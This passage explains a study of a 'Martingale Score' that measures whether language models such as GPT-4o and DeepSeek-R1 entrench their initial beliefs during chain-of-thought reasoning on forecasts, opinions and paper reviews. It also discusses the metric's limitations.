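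He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The models forecast real events, judged opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided from abstracts and reviews whether a conference should accept scientific papers. GPT-4o also scored the belief expressed at each stage of the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two people who scored small samples largely agreed with its scores (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72).

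The researchers also varied the prompts, telling the model to think critically, telling it to favour its initial view, or giving it neither instruction. With chain-of-thought reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instruction and subject had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for scientific papers and 0.103 for opinions, which usually can't be checked against a result.

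Asking the model to think critically hardly helped. Across all the experiments, the average score was 0.072 with that instruction, 0.075 with no instruction and 0.082 with an instruction to favour its initial view. The researchers also had two copies of a model debate each question. In forecasting, 12 of the 18 debate scores were slightly negative, and none of the 18 differed significantly from zero, so debate may reduce entrenchment on such questions. On scientific papers, however, every debate score was positive.

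Random errors by the judge are unlikely to explain the positive scores. If GPT-4o rated an early belief too high by chance, its later rating would tend to be lower, which would push the score down. Cautious wording is a more plausible explanation. A model that was already fairly sure might write tentatively at first and then state its view more plainly, so its expressed beliefs would move away from the middle without any error in its reasoning.

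The forecasts are some evidence against this explanation, because models that only became more frank should not become less accurate. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. With chain-of-thought reasoning, a Martingale Score near zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one slightly above it.

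This correlation across experimental conditions doesn't show that entrenchment caused the errors. The researchers found no clear relation to accuracy for scientific papers, possibly because acceptance decisions are unreliable. They also did not study reasoning models systematically, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested.

A model can score zero and still be subject to self-delusion. The imitator in the two-box game follows the martingale rule, so its score would be zero even as it became almost certain that the prize was in a box that holds it only half the time. A model that raised its belief by 0.1 on every question would also have a slope of zero, because the constant in the equation accounts for the change. To detect either error, researchers have to compare the model's beliefs with what turns out to be true, which they can do for forecasts but not for most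 of the opinions on r/ChangeMyView.
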